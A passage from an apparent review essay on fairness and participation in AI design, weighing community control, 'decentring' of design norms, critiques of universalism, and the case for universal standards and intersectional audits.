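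Outside pressure may have achieved more with the US Department of Homeland Security. Costanza-Chock reports that the department invited bids for software that would use social media profiles to predict which immigrants were "good" or "bad". After civil liberties and immigrant rights groups objected, the department announced that such a system was beyond "present day capabilities". That is a technical reason, so the protests may not have been decisive. They also did not stop the surveillance, because the department planned to hire 180 people to monitor the profiles of about 100,000 immigrants by hand.

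None of these cases settles who may speak for a community. If its members vote, a minority within it can lose every time, just as annotators from a small dialect group are outvoted when the majority decides a label. If its leaders decide, they may have more in common with the developers than with the community's poorest members. Advocates of community control therefore also need rules to protect people within the community.

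### Drop the universal human

Even a community with full control may accept the categories that a developer presents to it. Zhu and colleagues, who studied the well-being apps, therefore propose "decentring", in which a team identifies what its model treats as normal, such as a regular menstrual cycle, and redesigns the model around the cases it treats as exceptions. The proposal rests on Karen Barad's theory of agential realism, which holds that measuring something helps to create what is measured. On this view, an app that compares a user's cycle with a global average helps to create her experience of being normal or abnormal.

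A developer who accepted this would design some products differently. Zhu and colleagues suggest a period tracker that sorts cycles into clusters and helps users explore what might affect them, such as shift work, stress or hormones. The fitness app would treat the user and the user's social environment as two learners that keep changing each other, instead of learning a fixed preference and then acting on it. It could also show users how far its model of them differs from how they see themselves. The ring would take account of periods of transition, such as the days after a journey.

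Nobody has tested these proposals, which Zhu and colleagues call speculative. Designers might not need Barad's theory to come up with the tracker, because interviewing people with irregular cycles could lead them to a similar idea. The tracker would also have to collect sensitive information about stress, mood or sex drive, and it would have less data from people with highly variable cycles. Zhu and colleagues also quote a warning that decentring can create new and undesirable centres. An app that no longer offered a simple date could be less useful to the majority whose cycles are regular.

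The theory is more useful when the categories themselves are the problem. Interviews about a body scanner might lead to a clearer screen or more polite officers, while a team that asked whether the scanner needs "Male" and "Female" buttons could remove them. User research can lead to the same change, but only if the team lets participants challenge the categories.

### When universal language covers exclusion

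Zhu and colleagues also draw on Estrada (2020), who warns in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* that a superficial appeal to universalism can "provide cover for" self-serving or exclusive practices. Estrada argues that projects with names such as "AI for Humanity" do not define who counts as human or who decides. Meanwhile, governments and companies use AI to police, imprison and exploit vulnerable people.

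Estrada, however, mainly criticises policies that put human interests above all others, rather than biased data. The article focuses especially on the work of Joanna Bryson, who wrote *Robots should be slaves*. It does not compare projects that use universal language with projects that don't, so it shows that the language can hide exclusion but not that it causes it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a related historical argument about AI safety. Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it traces the modern idea of the human to a Western norm that defined Black and Indigenous people as less than human, and argues that calls to protect humanity from AI still leave Black people unprotected.

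A more practical version of the argument applies to fairness research itself. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues conducted 36 interviews and analysed AI projects in India, and found that methods developed in the West rest on assumptions that often fail there. Western audits usually compare groups by race and gender, but in India caste and religion can matter as much. The methods also assume that each record in a dataset belongs to one person, although several members of a family may share a phone. If a lender scores a woman by the activity on a shared phone, it may be scoring her husband or son as well, and an audit comparing women with men will count their activity as hers.

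Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that adapting a fairness measure to India is not enough when the affected communities have little power over the system and few ways to challenge it. Developers would first have to check whom the data describe and which groups face discrimination locally. This makes their criticism of universalism easier to test than Estrada's, because auditors can compare what they find using Western categories with what they find using local ones.

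### Keep a universal standard

Local standards are also risky, because the people with the most local power may set them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends universal values in *Women and Human Development* (2000), partly because local traditions have often denied women basic freedoms. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a minority outvoted in its own city can still appeal to a right that does not depend on the vote.

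Shared tests offer similar protection. The *Gender Shades* audit put pressure on companies because it tested all their products on the same photographs. If each company had chosen its own test, buyers could not have compared the products. Costanza-Chock, who argues that universalist design erases some groups, also calls for intersectional audits of all machine learning systems, which is itself a universal standard. A standard can require a system to work for every group without assuming that the groups are alike. For example, a minimum cancer detection rate for each group would require developers to notice the differences between groups.

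Defenders of a single standard can also object that sorting people into groups does harm. Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024), in *Challenging "Subgroup Fairness"*, argue that fixed categories such as race and gender can reinforce stereotypes by implying that some people need help while others are normal. They propose working with the people affected to develop personas that combine several sides of a person's identity, rather than treating everyone alike. They admit that personas are expensive to create and can themselves become stereotypes, and they have not yet tested the idea.

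Tailoring also makes products harder to scale, as both Mihalcea and colleagues and Sloane and colleagues observe. Suppose a program costs €1 million to build, and consulting residents costs €50,000 per city. For one city, consultation is about 5% of the total cost. For 100 cities, it costs €5 million, or 83% of the total. A company will be tempted to consult one city and sell the same program to the other 99. A defender of universal standards could accept this if the program passed the same strict test in every city. Sloane and colleagues instead argue that developers should budget for participation in each new setting and stop expecting products to spread at almost no extra cost.

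The best reply to the universal position is that a rule that applies to everyone can still fail a particular group. Costanza-Chock recounts a case from Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 article on intersectionality, in which Black women sued General Motors for discrimination. The court found no discrimination against women in general, because the company hired White women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people. The law protected every worker from race discrimination and sex discrimination, but it did not recognise the combination. In other cases, courts admitted statistics only on Black women, who were usually too few for a statistically valid claim. A universalist can answer that the courts should have applied the law better, but someone first had to notice that it was failing Black women, and they had the most reason to notice.

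### Disagreements about facts and about values

Researchers could settle some of these disputes because they are about facts. Two teams could build the same product, one with varied test users and one without, and compare the errors for each group of users. Researchers could also test a period tracker designed around irregular cycles against an ordinary one among people whose cycles vary. Neither review of participatory projects compared the resulting systems' error rates, so it is not known whether the few projects that shared real power produced fairer systems. Whether naming groups in an audit increases stereotyping is also a factual question, though people could agree on the answer and still disagree about whether finding hidden errors is worth the risk.

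Other disputes would remain even if all the facts were known. People disagree about how much extra cost or delay a majority should accept for the sake of a small group, and about whether those affected should be able to veto a system that works. Even if Smart Check had made fewer mistakes than caseworkers and treated every group alike, the welfare recipients on Amsterdam's council could still have objected to being scored by a computer, because fewer mistakes would not settle who had the right to decide.
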